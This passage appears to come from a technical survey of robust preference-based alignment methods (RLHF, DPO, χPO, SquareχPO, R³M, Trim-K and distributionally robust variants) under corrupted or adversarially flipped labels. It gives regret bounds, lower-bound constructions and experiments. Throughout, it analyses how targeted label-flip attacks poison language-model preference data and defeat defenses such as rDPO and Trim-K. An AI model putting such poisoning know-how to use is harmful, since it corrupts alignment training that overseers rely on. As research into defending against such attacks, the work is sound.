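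Their proof uses two actions. Suppose 1% of the data concern the first action, and all of those rewards are 1. The rest concern the second action, whose average reward is 0.5. If the data are uncorrupted, the first action is better by 0.5, and any method whose regret vanishes on uncorrupted data must eventually choose it. But an adversary with a budget of 1% could have produced the same dataset from a first action whose reward is always 0. In that case, choosing the first action causes a regret of 0.5 against the second action, which accounts for 99% of the data.

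A learner who knows that α may be 1% can ignore the first action and choose the second. If the data are in fact uncorrupted, this choice has a regret of 0.5, but only against a comparator that the data barely cover. Under uniform coverage, Zhang and colleagues' method needs no penalty, so it can adapt to an unknown α if its regression step can.

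## An adversary who alters only the labels

If the adversary cannot change the responses, the record of how often each pair was compared stays accurate, and so does any measure of coverage based on it. The learner therefore needs neither robust covariance estimates nor trimming, and the guarantees improve. Two 2025 papers with overlapping authors study this case, one for strong corruption with linear rewards and the other for Huber corruption with general policy classes.

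### One regression problem for RLHF and DPO

Zhou and colleagues analyze RLHF and DPO together by reducing both to logistic regression. With a linear reward, the labels follow a logistic regression model in which the first response wins with probability σ(⟨θ*, x⟩), where x is the difference between the two responses' features. For DPO with log-linear policies, the implicit reward difference is ⟨β(θ − θ_ref), x⟩, where θ_ref holds the parameters of π_ref. If the policy class contains the optimal regularized policy, the labels again follow logistic regression, with different true weights. A single bound on the error in the weights therefore applies to both methods.

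The estimator is ordinary maximum likelihood, with rDPO's correction if someone has also flipped labels at a known rate. Suppose x has length at most 1 and the true weights have length at most B. Under strong corruption of a fraction α of the labels, with probability at least 1 − δ

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_(Σ̂ + λI) ≤ constant × ( √α/s + √((d + log(1/δ))/n)/s + B√λ ).

Here Σ̂ is the average of xxᵀ over the data, and s is again the smallest slope of σ. The last two terms vanish as n grows if λ shrinks like d/n.

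The square root comes from the norm for gradients, which gives more weight to directions that the data rarely cover. Each altered label shifts the gradient of the log-loss by x/n. If one feature differs in only a fraction α of the comparisons, the adversary can alter all of those labels and shift the gradient by α in that direction. The variance in that direction is also α, so the norm divides the shift by √α, which gives √α. Zhou and colleagues show that no other arrangement of the altered labels gives a larger value.

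A pessimistic learner turns this error into a regret bound whose permanent term is of order

√(dκα)/s,

where κ is the comparator's relative condition number. The method of Mandal and colleagues, whose adversary can also alter responses, has a rate of α^(1/4) under the same coverage assumption. The pessimistic learner must include √α/s in the width of its confidence set, so it still has to know α.

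### A linear rate under uniform coverage

The rate improves under uniform coverage, where the smallest eigenvalue ξ of the average of xxᵀ is positive. The altered labels shift the gradient by a vector of length at most α. The log-loss has curvature of at least order sξ in every direction, so the error in the fitted weights is at most of order α/(sξ), plus a statistical term. A greedy policy has regret of at most twice this error, so pessimism is unnecessary here.

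Unlike the theorem of Mandal and colleagues, this bound covers the earlier example of 1,000 comparisons in which every pair differs by 0.1 in a single feature and the adversary reverses ten labels. The gradient shifts by 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, the slope at the fitted reward difference is 0.24, and ξ is 0.01. The predicted change in the weight is therefore 0.001 / (0.24 × 0.01) ≈ 0.42, and the actual change was 0.43.

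Zhou and colleagues conjecture that α/ξ is the best possible rate. In the best case, where ξ is about 1/d, this rate matches the lower bound of Zhang and colleagues for numerical rewards, apart from the factor 1/s.

A single pair of responses shows why both bounds contain the factor 1/s. If the two responses have equal rewards and the adversary changes 1% of the labels from wins to losses, the fitted reward difference moves from 0 to −0.04. If the true difference is 5, the better response wins 99.3% of comparisons when the labels are unaltered. The same attack lowers this share to 98.3% and the fitted difference to 4.1. If the adversary instead changes the 0.7% of labels that are losses into wins, the better response wins every comparison, and the fitted difference rises to the largest value permitted.

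### Single-policy coverage for RLHF, all-policy coverage for DPO

For DPO, the permanent term is of order B√(κ_Π α)/s, where κ_Π is the largest relative condition number of any policy in the class and s now refers to implicit rewards. Zhou and colleagues point out that, when the weights have typical length √d, this bound differs substantively from the one for pessimistic RLHF only in its coverage coefficient.

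The difference arises because DPO has no confidence set and so cannot use pessimism. The proof for DPO bounds the regret by the KL divergence between the best regularized policy and the learned one, and this divergence depends on the feature covariance under some policy between the two. Nobody knows in advance which policy that is, so the bound has to allow for every policy in the class.

The two coefficients can differ widely. Suppose π_ref gives responses A and B a probability of 49.5% each and a third response 1%, and the features distinguish all three. For a comparator that always chooses A, κ is about 1. For DPO, κ_Π is about 25, because the class includes policies that choose the third response half the time. An adversary who can alter 1% of the labels can decide about half of the comparisons that involve the third response. A pessimistic learner whose confidence set allows for this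 attack will avoid that response. DPO fits the altered labels as if they were correct, so the learned policy may choose it often. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2024 proof that standard DPO cannot avoid depending on κ_Π even when the labels are uncorrupted.

### χPO and its squared-error version

Huang and colleagues introduced χPO to give a DPO-style method a guarantee that needs only single-policy coverage. It works with any policy class that contains the relevant regularized policy. χPO adds a chi-squared penalty to the usual KL penalty, which acts as pessimism because the chi-squared divergence measures how much a change of policy can amplify reward errors. The optimal policy π_β under the combined penalty satisfies

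r*(x, a) = β · ϕ( π_β(a|x)/π_ref(a|x) ) + a function of the prompt, with ϕ(u) = u + log u.

In DPO, ϕ(u) is log u, so the change affects only one line of code, but it has a large effect on the policy. If one response has density ratio 1 and another has a reward higher by 1, then at β = 0.1 the KL penalty alone allows the better response a density ratio of about 22,000. Under χPO, the ratio solves u + log u = 11, which gives 8.8.

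χPO keeps DPO's log loss. In *SquareχPO*, Zhou and colleagues replace it with the squared difference between the label (1 or 0) and the predicted probability, a measure known as the Brier score. The method first clips each predicted reward difference to at most 2R_max in size. Under Huber corruption at rate α, the original analysis bounds the regret by a constant times

e^(2R_max) · (V_max/R_max) · √C · ( √(log(|Π|/δ)/n) + √α ),

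where |Π| is the number of policies, V_max bounds the implicit reward differences, and C is the comparator's averaged density ratio. The permanent term is thus of order √(Cα). According to Zhou and colleagues, no earlier alignment method had a meaningful guarantee under Huber corruption for general classes.

### What a bounded loss changes

The squared error on one label is at most 1, while the log loss has no upper limit. This makes no difference on a single pair, because minimizing either loss fits the observed share of votes. The fits differ when one reward function has to fit several pairs at once.

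Suppose the true reward difference is 5 in half of the comparisons and 0 in the other half. Huber corruption at 1% affects only the pairs with a difference of 5 and always favours the worse response, which lowers the better response's win rate from 99.3% to 98.3%. A rival reward function matches this corrupted rate exactly but is wrong on the pairs with no difference. With unlimited data, the rival still has a lower expected log loss than the true reward function if its error on those pairs is below 5.1 percentage points. Under squared error, the limit is 1 point. The 1% corruption can therefore cause an error of 0.2 in the estimated reward difference on unaffected pairs under log loss, but only 0.04 under squared error.

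*Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (Weng, He and Zhou, 2025) leaves open whether the log loss has any guarantee under Huber corruption, because the loss is unbounded. If the true reward has a limited range, a short calculation gives one for unlimited data. The divergence between the corrupted label probabilities and the true ones is at most α²/s on every pair. The maximum likelihood fit has an average divergence from the corrupted probabilities no larger than this, so by Pinsker's inequality its root-mean-square error in probability is at most α(1 + 1/√(2s)). For reward differences up to 5, this bound is 9.7α, compared with 2α for squared error. The log loss is therefore usable, but its guarantee worsens exponentially with the reward range even before the learner converts probabilities into rewards.

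When the only corruption is random flips, the choice of loss seems to matter little. Weng and colleagues prove that the exact likelihood of the noisy labels achieves the same near-optimal rate as the corrected losses. They also trained GPT-2 Large on 1,442 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, with 38% of the labels flipped. The win rates against the starting model were 61.5% for the exact likelihood, 62.0% for the corrected log loss and 61.6% for squared error.

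### From √(Cα) to √C · α

Zhou and colleagues suspected that their treatment of α was too pessimistic because it did not fully use the structure of Huber corruption. Weng and colleagues confirmed this in December 2025 by proving that the same algorithm has a permanent term of order √C · α. The factors that depend on V_max and the reward range stay the same.

With unlimited data, the improvement takes one line. Let e be the root-mean-square error of the fitted probabilities. Huber corruption moves the average label on each pair by at most α, and the least-squares fit is at least as close to the corrupted averages as the truth is. Expanding the squares gives

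e² ≤ 2α · (average absolute error) ≤ 2αe, and so e ≤ 2α.

The original proof replaced the error on the right-hand side with its largest possible value, 1, which gives only e² ≤ 2α. Weng and colleagues get the finite-sample version by treating the corrupted averages as a regression target that differs from the true function by a small amount everywhere.

In practice, the learner needs at least a rough upper bound on α, even though the algorithm's loss does not contain α and Weng and colleagues call the method adaptive to the corruption level. The theorem assumes a suitable β, and the proof uses a value proportional to the total error, including the part due to corruption. If the learner underestimates that error by a factor of ten, the regret bound becomes about 3.4 times as large. If the learner shrinks β like 1/√n, as if the labels were uncorrupted, the guarantee is eventually lost altogether.

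The constants are also large. For R_max = V_max = 1 and C = 10, combining e ≤ 2α with the constants in the proof gives a permanent term of about 290α. This is below the reward range only if α is under 0.34%.

The key step fails under strong corruption, because the adversary can move the average label on a rare pair by far more than α. But the weaker rate still holds, by the following argument, which is a new derivation, not a published theorem. Changing one label alters the difference between two candidates' squared errors by at most 2. The fitted policy's average squared error on the honest labels therefore exceeds the truth's by at most 2α. The standard bound for least squares holds for all candidates at once, so it applies however the adversary chose the labels. It bounds e² by 4α plus a statistical term, and the regret theorem for SquareχPO then gives a permanent term of order √(Cα).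 Weng and colleagues list guarantees for general classes under stronger, adaptive corruption as an open problem. This derivation covers an adversary who inspects everything but alters only labels.

### How much an adversary can force

The earlier argument with two indistinguishable problems also works here, because it needs only altered labels. Suppose a single prompt has a response that π_ref produces 10% of the time, and all other responses have equal reward. For a policy that always picks the rare response, C is 10 under both the maximum and the averaged definition. About 18% of the comparisons are between that response and a different one. A strong adversary with a budget of 1% can make these comparisons look evenly split, whether the rare response truly wins 55.5% or 44.5% of them. The reward differences in the two cases are about +0.22 and −0.22, so the expected regret is at least 0.11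 in one of them. In general, this construction forces regret of order min(1, Cα) when rewards have a fixed range.

Under Huber corruption at 1%, the adversary can disguise only a much smaller reward difference on the same pair. The two problems look alike if, before corruption, the rare response wins about 50.5% of the time in one and 49.5% in the other. The reward differences are then ±0.02, and the adversary can force a regret of 0.01, regardless of how rare the response is.

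With many prompts, a strong adversary can do more than the single-prompt construction suggests, if C is the averaged coefficient. This is also a new derivation. Suppose that on 45% of prompts π_ref gives one response a probability of 5%, and that this response is either better or worse than the alternatives by 1. On the other prompts all responses are equally good. The comparator picks the rare response wherever it is better and otherwise follows π_ref, so

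C = 0.55 + 0.45 × 20 = 9.55.

About 4.3% of the comparisons are informative, and the better response wins 73% of them. The adversary can hide this by altering 23% of the labels on those comparisons, or 0.99% of all labels in the dataset. This forces a regret of half of 45%, or about 0.22.

Dividing both the share of affected prompts and the probability of the rare response by ten leaves C close to 10. The number of labels the adversary needs to alter falls by a factor of nearly 100, but the regret falls only by a factor of 10. The lower bound is therefore of order √(Cα), as long as this is below the reward range. Together with the upper bound for SquareχPO, the lower bound shows that 1/2 is the right exponent for strong corruption and averaged coverage.

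This is relevant to a gap that Zhou and colleagues point out between their √α rate and the known lower bound, which is linear in α. In the construction, κ rises from 10 to 100 after the division by ten, so it remains open whether a linear rate is possible when κ is fixed, which is the case their final theorem covers.

The table compares the rates at α = 1% and C = 10. It omits constants and factors that depend on the reward range, so only the relative sizes are meaningful.

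| Corruption | Result | Order | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Forced regret, maximum density ratio C | Cα | 0.10 |
| Strong | Forced regret, averaged density ratio C | √(Cα) | 0.32 |
| Strong | SquareχPO, extended to strong corruption | √(Cα) | 0.32 |
| Huber | Forced regret | α | 0.01 |
| Huber | SquareχPO, original analysis | √(Cα) | 0.32 |
| Huber | SquareχPO, improved analysis | √C · α | 0.03 |

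### Removing the coverage factor under Huber corruption

Weng and colleagues describe their bound as tight up to the factor that contains √C. For least squares, that factor reflects a real loss of accuracy. In the earlier regression example, least squares selects a function with a large error on 1% of the data over a flat function that is wrong by 0.05 everywhere. Huber corruption at 10% can raise the average label from 0.50 to 0.55 at every point. The true function would then differ from the average label by 0.05 everywhere, as the flat function did, and least squares would reject it.

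Disagreement-based regression was designed for this situation. Its assumption holds here with a maximum error of α, because the true reward predicts the average corrupted label to within α on every pair, whether rare or common. The proof by Weng and colleagues already contains this observation, but combining it with disagreement-based regression and pessimism is new and unpublished.

Suppose the reward class F contains the truth, and set the filter's threshold to 3α on predicted probabilities. Wherever a candidate differs from the truth by at least 3α, it is at least 2α away from the corrupted average, while the truth is at most α away. The truth therefore wins this contest in expectation, whatever the adversary does within the Huber model. The pessimistic version of the method, described earlier, then keeps the truth among its plausible rewards with high probability, and

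regret ≤ 3α/s + (1/s) · √(3CB),

where C is again the comparator's averaged density ratio and B, which shrinks like 1/n, is the statistical bound from the theorem of Amortila and colleagues. Coverage now multiplies only the statistical term. The permanent term matches the forced regret in its dependence on α, though not in the factor 1/s.

For rewards between 0 and 1 and α = 1%, the filter's permanent term is 0.15. With a least-squares fit, the probability error of 2α is amplified by √C/s, which gives 0.32 at C = 10 and 3.2 at C = 1,000. The filter therefore matters most for comparators far from π_ref. The learner must still know α to set the threshold, and the search is still intractable for a large class.

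This approach cannot work against a strong adversary, who can replace every label on a pair that makes up less than α of the data. No error bound smaller than 1 therefore holds for every pair.

### Preferences that no reward explains

Zhou and colleagues also extend SquareχPO to preferences that may be cyclic. Without a reward function, the goal is the minimax winner, the policy with the highest worst-case win rate against any rival. The duality gap replaces regret. It is twice the difference between the best rival's win rate and loss rate against the learned policy.

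The algorithm has two stages. It first fits a general preference function to the labels by least squares. It then improves a policy by self-play: in each round, the current policy supplies an opponent's response, and the fitted preference for beating that response serves as the reward. This stage needs new pairs of responses from π_ref but no further labels. Corruption therefore enters only through the fitted preference function, and its contribution to the duality gap is at most of order

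C_uni · √(α · log|Π|).

C_uni is the largest value of π(a|x)π_MW(b|x)/(π_ref(a|x)π_ref(b|x)) over all policies π, prompts and pairs of responses, where π_MW is the minimax winner. The data must therefore cover the winner's responses together with those of every possible rival. If π_ref gives ten responses with equal probability, the winner always gives the same one, and rivals can also always give a single response, then C_uni is 100. The corresponding C in the Bradley-Terry case is 10, and it enters the bound only through its square root. Huang and colleagues proved that no method can succeed with only single-policy coverage when preferences are general.

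The sharper regression bound of Weng and colleagues applies unchanged to the first stage. Substituting it into the proof and adjusting the number of self-play rounds reduces the corruption term to order C_uni · α · √(log|Π|), though they do not state this result.

### Corruption before and after privatization

To correct for deliberate privacy flips at rate ρ, the learner rescales labels by a factor c = 1/(1 − 2ρ). This correction magnifies tampering that happens after the flips, while tampering before the flips keeps its original size on average.

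Suppose a beats b 60% of the time, random flips reverse 27% of the labels, and Huber corruption replaces 10% of the labels with votes for b. If the corruption comes before the flips, the learner corrects for the flips and estimates that a wins 54% of the time. If the corruption comes after the flips, a wins about 49% of the observed comparisons, and the same correction lowers this to 48%, so the learner ranks b above a.

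The penalty for corrupting labels after privatization rather than before differs between results. Under strong corruption, the bound of Zhou and colleagues has a permanent term proportional to √α if corruption comes before privatization and to c√α if it comes after. They believe that the factor c is necessary under uniform coverage but that √c might be enough without such coverage. The strong-corruption argument for SquareχPO supports this conjecture. A label altered after privatization can change the difference between two candidates' squared errors by c times as much as one altered before, so e² is of order cα and the regret is of order √(Ccα). For Huber corruption, the improved analysis gives √C · α if corruption comes first and √C · cα if it comes last. Weng and colleagues use known lower bounds for bandits to show that the factor c is unavoidable there.

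Both groups of experiments on this question used GPT-2 Large and the synthetic financial advice described earlier, with 10% corruption. The table shows win rates against the starting model, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Flip rate | Corruption first | Corruption last |
|---|---|---|---|
| rDPO | 27% | 69.6% | 65.4% |
| rDPO | 38% | 64.4% | 58.6% |
| χPO | 38% | 64.2% | 59.8% |
| SquareχPO | 38% | 67.0% | 60.0% |

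Corruption after the flips is worse in every row, as the theory predicts, but the test is weak because the simulated adversary chose comparisons at random and set their labels to the opposite of the true preference. With a flip rate of 38%, 40% of the final labels are wrong if corruption comes first and 44% if it comes last. The experiments therefore compare two rates of random error, and none includes an adversary who selects which labels to alter.

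## Targeted label flips in language-model training

A real attacker would pick the label flips that move the policy furthest, rather than flip labels at random. Several methods try to find or down-weight bad labels, but their guarantees concern the fitted reward, the training loss or the distance to another policy, not regret.

### R³M: an offset for every comparison

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong et al., 2024) treats bad labels as rare outliers. Its method, R³M, gives each comparison its own offset δ_i. The recorded winner has probability σ(u_i + δ_i) of being preferred, where u_i is the winner's fitted reward minus the loser's. A large positive offset can explain a label that contradicts the reward model. To keep most offsets at zero, the loss includes an ℓ1 penalty of λ|δ_i| for each comparison.

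Training alternates between two steps. With the reward model fixed, the best offset is

δ_i = max( log(1/λ − 1) − u_i, 0 ).

With the offsets fixed, R³M takes an ordinary gradient step on the reward model. The offsets cap each comparison's gradient weight at λ, whereas the weight in an ordinary fit, as in DPO, is σ(−u_i).

The cap also applies to honest labels that favor the worse response. In the earlier pair, a beats b 80% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1.39. With λ = 0.5 and unlimited votes, R³M estimates this difference as 1.18 when 20% of labels are randomly flipped, much closer than the 0.75 from an ordinary fit. Without flips, it overestimates the difference as 1.95 because it discounts the honest votes for b. Luo and colleagues criticize the ℓ1 penalty for this kind of bias. If most votes on a pair are false, R³M still ranks the wrong response first.

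### What the guarantee on the reward covers

The theorem of Bukharin and colleagues assumes one separate reward for each of m prompt-response pairs, K outliers among n comparisons, and offsets of limited size. With high probability, the mean squared error in the reward differences over the data is at most

(4/s²) · (4K/n + C₀m/n),

where C₀ is a constant and s is the slope of σ at the largest possible sum of reward difference and offset. The bound goes to zero only if the number of outliers grows more slowly than the dataset. If a constant fraction α of labels is bad, the root-mean-square error is of order √α/s, the same rate that Zhou and colleagues proved for ordinary maximum likelihood.

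The two rates agree because the theorem sets the penalty so high that it corresponds to λ = 1 in the formula above. An offset of one unit always reduces the log loss by less than one unit, so every offset is zero. The theorem therefore describes ordinary maximum likelihood with bounded rewards, and R³M flags no outliers at this setting. In practice, R³M uses a smaller λ, which the theorem does not cover.

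Bukharin and colleagues refer to Zhu and colleagues' analysis for regret. That analysis needs either all-policy coverage or a pessimistic learner whose confidence set allows for the outliers. Constructing such a set requires a bound on K. R³M maximizes the fitted reward without pessimism.

Luo and colleagues prove that their method, RW-DPO, can tolerate a constant share of flips. For linear rewards, it recovers the direction of the true weights as n grows, provided that reward differences grow faster than log n and the initial fit points in roughly the right direction. The initial fit matters because a reversed reward function, with honest labels treated as flips and flips as honest, has the same likelihood. That fit comes from plain DPO, so a targeted attack could push it too far from the right direction for the result to hold.

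In their experiment closest to a targeted attack, Bukharin and colleagues trained policies for three simulated robots using a labeller who got the clearest comparisons wrong. With a quarter of the labels wrong, policies trained with R³M achieved 21%, 26% and 16% of the return achievable with the true reward, compared with 9%, 21% and 8% for ordinary fitting. R³M did better on every robot, but both methods largely failed.

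The researchers also trained Llama 2 7B on existing human preferences. With Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge, the DPO version of R³M beat the starting model in 64.1% of dialogues and 62.1% of summaries, while standard DPO beat it in 59.9% and 57.7%. R³M gave nonzero offsets to 1.2% of the dialogue comparisons and 10.8% of the summary comparisons. When the researchers added label flips to these datasets, they chose the labels at random.

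### Trimming by potential impact

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* describes a defense that removes the comparisons whose labels would do the most damage if they were false, without trying to identify which labels are false.

For log-linear policies, the defender can calculate the damage from a flipped label before training. Let v be the features of the preferred response minus those of the other, and let z be the corresponding difference in implicit reward. An honest label contributes −βσ(−z)v to the gradient of the DPO loss, and a flipped label contributes βσ(z)v. Since σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1, a flip shifts the gradient by βv, whatever the current policy. The comparison's impact score is the length of βv, which is the same whether or not the label has already been flipped.

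The method, Trim-K, deletes the K comparisons with the highest scores and runs DPO on the rest. A softer version keeps those comparisons but gives them less weight. Trimmed likelihood, by contrast, drops the labels that are least likely under the current fit.

The guarantee holds for every fixed set of at most K flips, including one chosen by an attacker who knows the defense. It compares the gradient used in training with the gradient of DPO on the full dataset with honest labels. Let N be the number of comparisons, T the sum of the deleted scores and q the highest remaining score. The two gradients differ by at most

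(defense bias) + Kq/(N − K), where the defense bias is at most (Kq + T)/N.

The defense bias is the change that deleting comparisons causes even when all labels are uncorrupted. The other term bounds the effect of the flips that remain after trimming.

Suppose that ten of 1,000 comparisons have a score of 1, the rest have a score of 0.1, and K is 10. An attacker can shift the plain DPO gradient by up to 0.010. Trimming reduces this to 0.001, but the bound on the defense bias is 0.011, so the total is 0.012. On every dataset, this total is never smaller than the worst-case shift for plain DPO, because that shift is at most T/N and the bias bound already includes T/N. The bound alone therefore cannot show that trimming helps. Trimming helps when the actual bias is well below its bound, for example when the deleted comparisons have nearly the same average gradient as the others.

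The gradient bound implies a bound on the policy if training stays within a fixed distance of the reference parameters and the remaining comparisons cover all directions in which the parameters move. The loss then has curvature of at least some μ > 0. If Δ is the total gradient bound, the attacked parameters stay within Δ/μ of the honest DPO parameters at every training step, and the KL divergence between the two policies is at most ½(Δ/μ)².

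### Tests with 48,000 flipped labels

The main experiment used 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset built from Reddit. The policy was log-linear, with 384 features from a small frozen text encoder. The researchers flipped 30% of the labels either at random, on the comparisons with the highest impact scores, or in a targeted pattern that steered DPO towards a policy the attacker had chosen.

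They also tested three methods that earlier work calls distributionally robust. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) introduced Dr. DPO, and *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) introduced WDPO and KLDPO. The table shows the KL divergence from the policy that DPO learns from honest labels, measured over 100 candidate responses per prompt, where lower is better. The regularized versions add a quadratic penalty for moving away from the reference parameters.

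| Method | No attack | Random | Highest impact | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO, regularized | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K, regularized | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
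| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

In the no-attack column, the defender knows there are no flips and sets K to 0. If the defender wrongly assumes 48,000 flips, Trim-K moves 0.018 away from honest DPO. The distance is also 0.018 under the highest-impact attack, because trimming removes every flip and leaves only the defense bias.

Trim-K does worse than no defense against the targeted attack. It deletes 48,000 comparisons, but these include only 42% of the flipped ones. The share of flipped labels in the remaining data therefore falls only from 30% to 25%, while Trim-K also removes 27,768 honest comparisons with high impact. In the regularized version, most of the improvement comes from the penalty, and trimming reduces the divergence by a further 9%.

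The penalty worsens results when the attack is weak. In a smaller test on the same dataset, with 5% targeted flips and a different version of the divergence, DPO scored 0.015 and regularized Trim-K scored 0.030. At 30%, regularized Trim-K did better, scoring 0.039 against 0.110 for DPO.

### Why rDPO and Dr. DPO fail against targeted flips

rDPO had the true flip rate and came closest to honest DPO under random flips, but it had the largest divergence of all methods under the targeted attack. The constant shift βv explains why. Let A be the shift that an attack causes in the average gradient, and V the shift that would result from flipping every label. Inserting these into the rDPO loss shows that its gradient differs from that of honest DPO by

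(A − ρV)/(1 − 2ρ).

Random flips at rate ρ give A = ρV on average, so rDPO's correction cancels the error on average. A targeted attack can make A point in a different direction from V. rDPO then subtracts the wrong vector and, at ρ = 0.3, multiplies the remaining error by 2.5.

Dr. DPO fails for a different reason. Its loss is

−β′ · log( average of exp(−ℓ/β′) ),

where ℓ is the DPO loss on a comparison and β′ is a separate setting. At the default β′ = 1, exp(−ℓ) is the probability that the policy assigns to the label, so training maximizes the average probability of the labels. Labels that the policy already finds likely get more weight. This works as long as honest labels dominate, because the policy fits them first and then discounts the flips. Once an attacker's labels dominate some part of the data, the policy can fit those and discount the honest ones.

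The effect is extreme on a single pair. In the earlier example of Huber corruption, response a wins 55% of uncorrupted comparisons but only 49.5% of the observed ones. DPO estimates that b is better by 0.02, while Dr. DPO with β′ = 1 makes b's advantage as large as the policy class allows.

Wu and colleagues tested only random flips. When they flipped 40% of the labels in Anthropic's dialogue data, Pythia 2.8B trained with Dr. DPO beat the dataset's preferred responses 61.7% of the time, compared with 53.5% for rDPO and 49.0% for DPO.

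Dr. DPO is described as optimizing against the worst case, but its formula picks the nearby data distribution under which the policy's predictions look best. According to the paper's theorem, the Dr. DPO loss plus a term that vanishes with more data is an upper bound on the loss under any nearby distribution. This cannot hold in general. If half of the comparisons have a loss of 0.1 and half a loss of 1.0, the Dr. DPO loss at β′ = 1 is 0.45, which is below the average loss of 0.55 on the unchanged data.

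### Distributionally robust DPO

True distributionally robust optimization chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case expected loss over all distributions within some distance of the training data. It addresses differences between the training data and later use. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 survey, lists variation among annotators, selection bias and drift over time as causes.

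Distributionally robust methods differ in which parts of the data distribution they allow to shift. WDPO and KLDPO consider shifts in the joint distribution of prompts, responses and labels, measured by Wasserstein distance and KL divergence respectively. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) focuses on shifts in the prompt distribution. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) sets separate limits on shifts in the mix of groups, the prompts within each group and the preference labels.

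If the honest distribution is within the chosen distance, the worst-case loss is an upper bound on the honest loss, but the method may not recover honest preferences. In the earlier pair, a wins 80% of honest votes but 68% of observed ones. A learner that allows each vote share to be off by 12 percentage points allows for every share from 56% to 80%, which just includes the true share. The worst case for any policy that prefers a is 56%, so the learner fits a reward difference of 0.24, even further from the truth than plain DPO's. The learner guards against further changes in the same direction as the flips but does not undo the flips.

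The results for WDPO and KLDPO fit this conservative pattern, with divergence close to 0.1 in every column, including the one without an attack. The tested version of WDPO adds a penalty that grows with distance from the reference parameters, so it resembles the quadratic regularizer. The penalty makes the model hard to manipulate with flipped labels, but it also reduces how much the model learns from uncorrupted ones.

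Jian and Yang's guarantee has a similar limit. For log-linear policies and uniform coverage, the fitted parameters approach those of the best worst-case policy at a rate of n^(−1/4), where n is the size of the smallest group, so even unlimited data would still produce the cautious policy.

### From these guarantees to regret

For log-linear policies, a regret bound for Trim-K follows in one step, though the published analysis stops at KL divergence. By Pinsker's inequality, two policies whose KL divergence is at most ½(Δ/μ)² differ in expected reward by at most R_max · Δ/(2μ), where R_max is the range of the reward. Hence

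regret of Trim-K ≤ regret of DPO on honest labels + R_max · Δ/(2μ).

The added term is far too large to be useful in the main experiment. With 384 features and β = 1, it exceeds 160 · R_max at a flip rate of 30%, even if trimming causes no bias. It can fall below R_max only if the attacker flips fewer than about one label in 385. The term is this large because μ depends on the least-covered direction, and 384 directions share a limited amount of variation.

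Staying close to honest DPO also preserves any mistakes it makes because of a small policy class or poor coverage.

The argument fails at an earlier step for neural policies. A flip still shifts the gradient by β times the difference between the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities, but this difference changes during training. Scores computed at the start may therefore rank the comparisons wrongly later. The loss is also no longer convex, so there may be no positive μ for which a small gradient error guarantees a small change in the policy.

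The only neural test of Trim-K used a network with eight hidden units on top of frozen text features and 6,000 comparisons. With 30% targeted flips, the divergence from honest DPO was 0.213 for DPO, 0.297 for Trim-K, 0.141 for regularized DPO and 0.115 for regularized Trim-K. Recomputing the scores every 500 steps lowered the divergence for regularized Trim-K to 0.106.

*Tuning without Peeking* (2025) proposes a method of post-training language models and bounds the probability that tampering changes the final model at all. This guarantee does not require a log-linear policy. The number of preferences an attacker must control per round to have a significant effect grows with the square root of the number of users. The result does not bound how much reward the model loses if an attack succeeds, or how good the model is without an attack.
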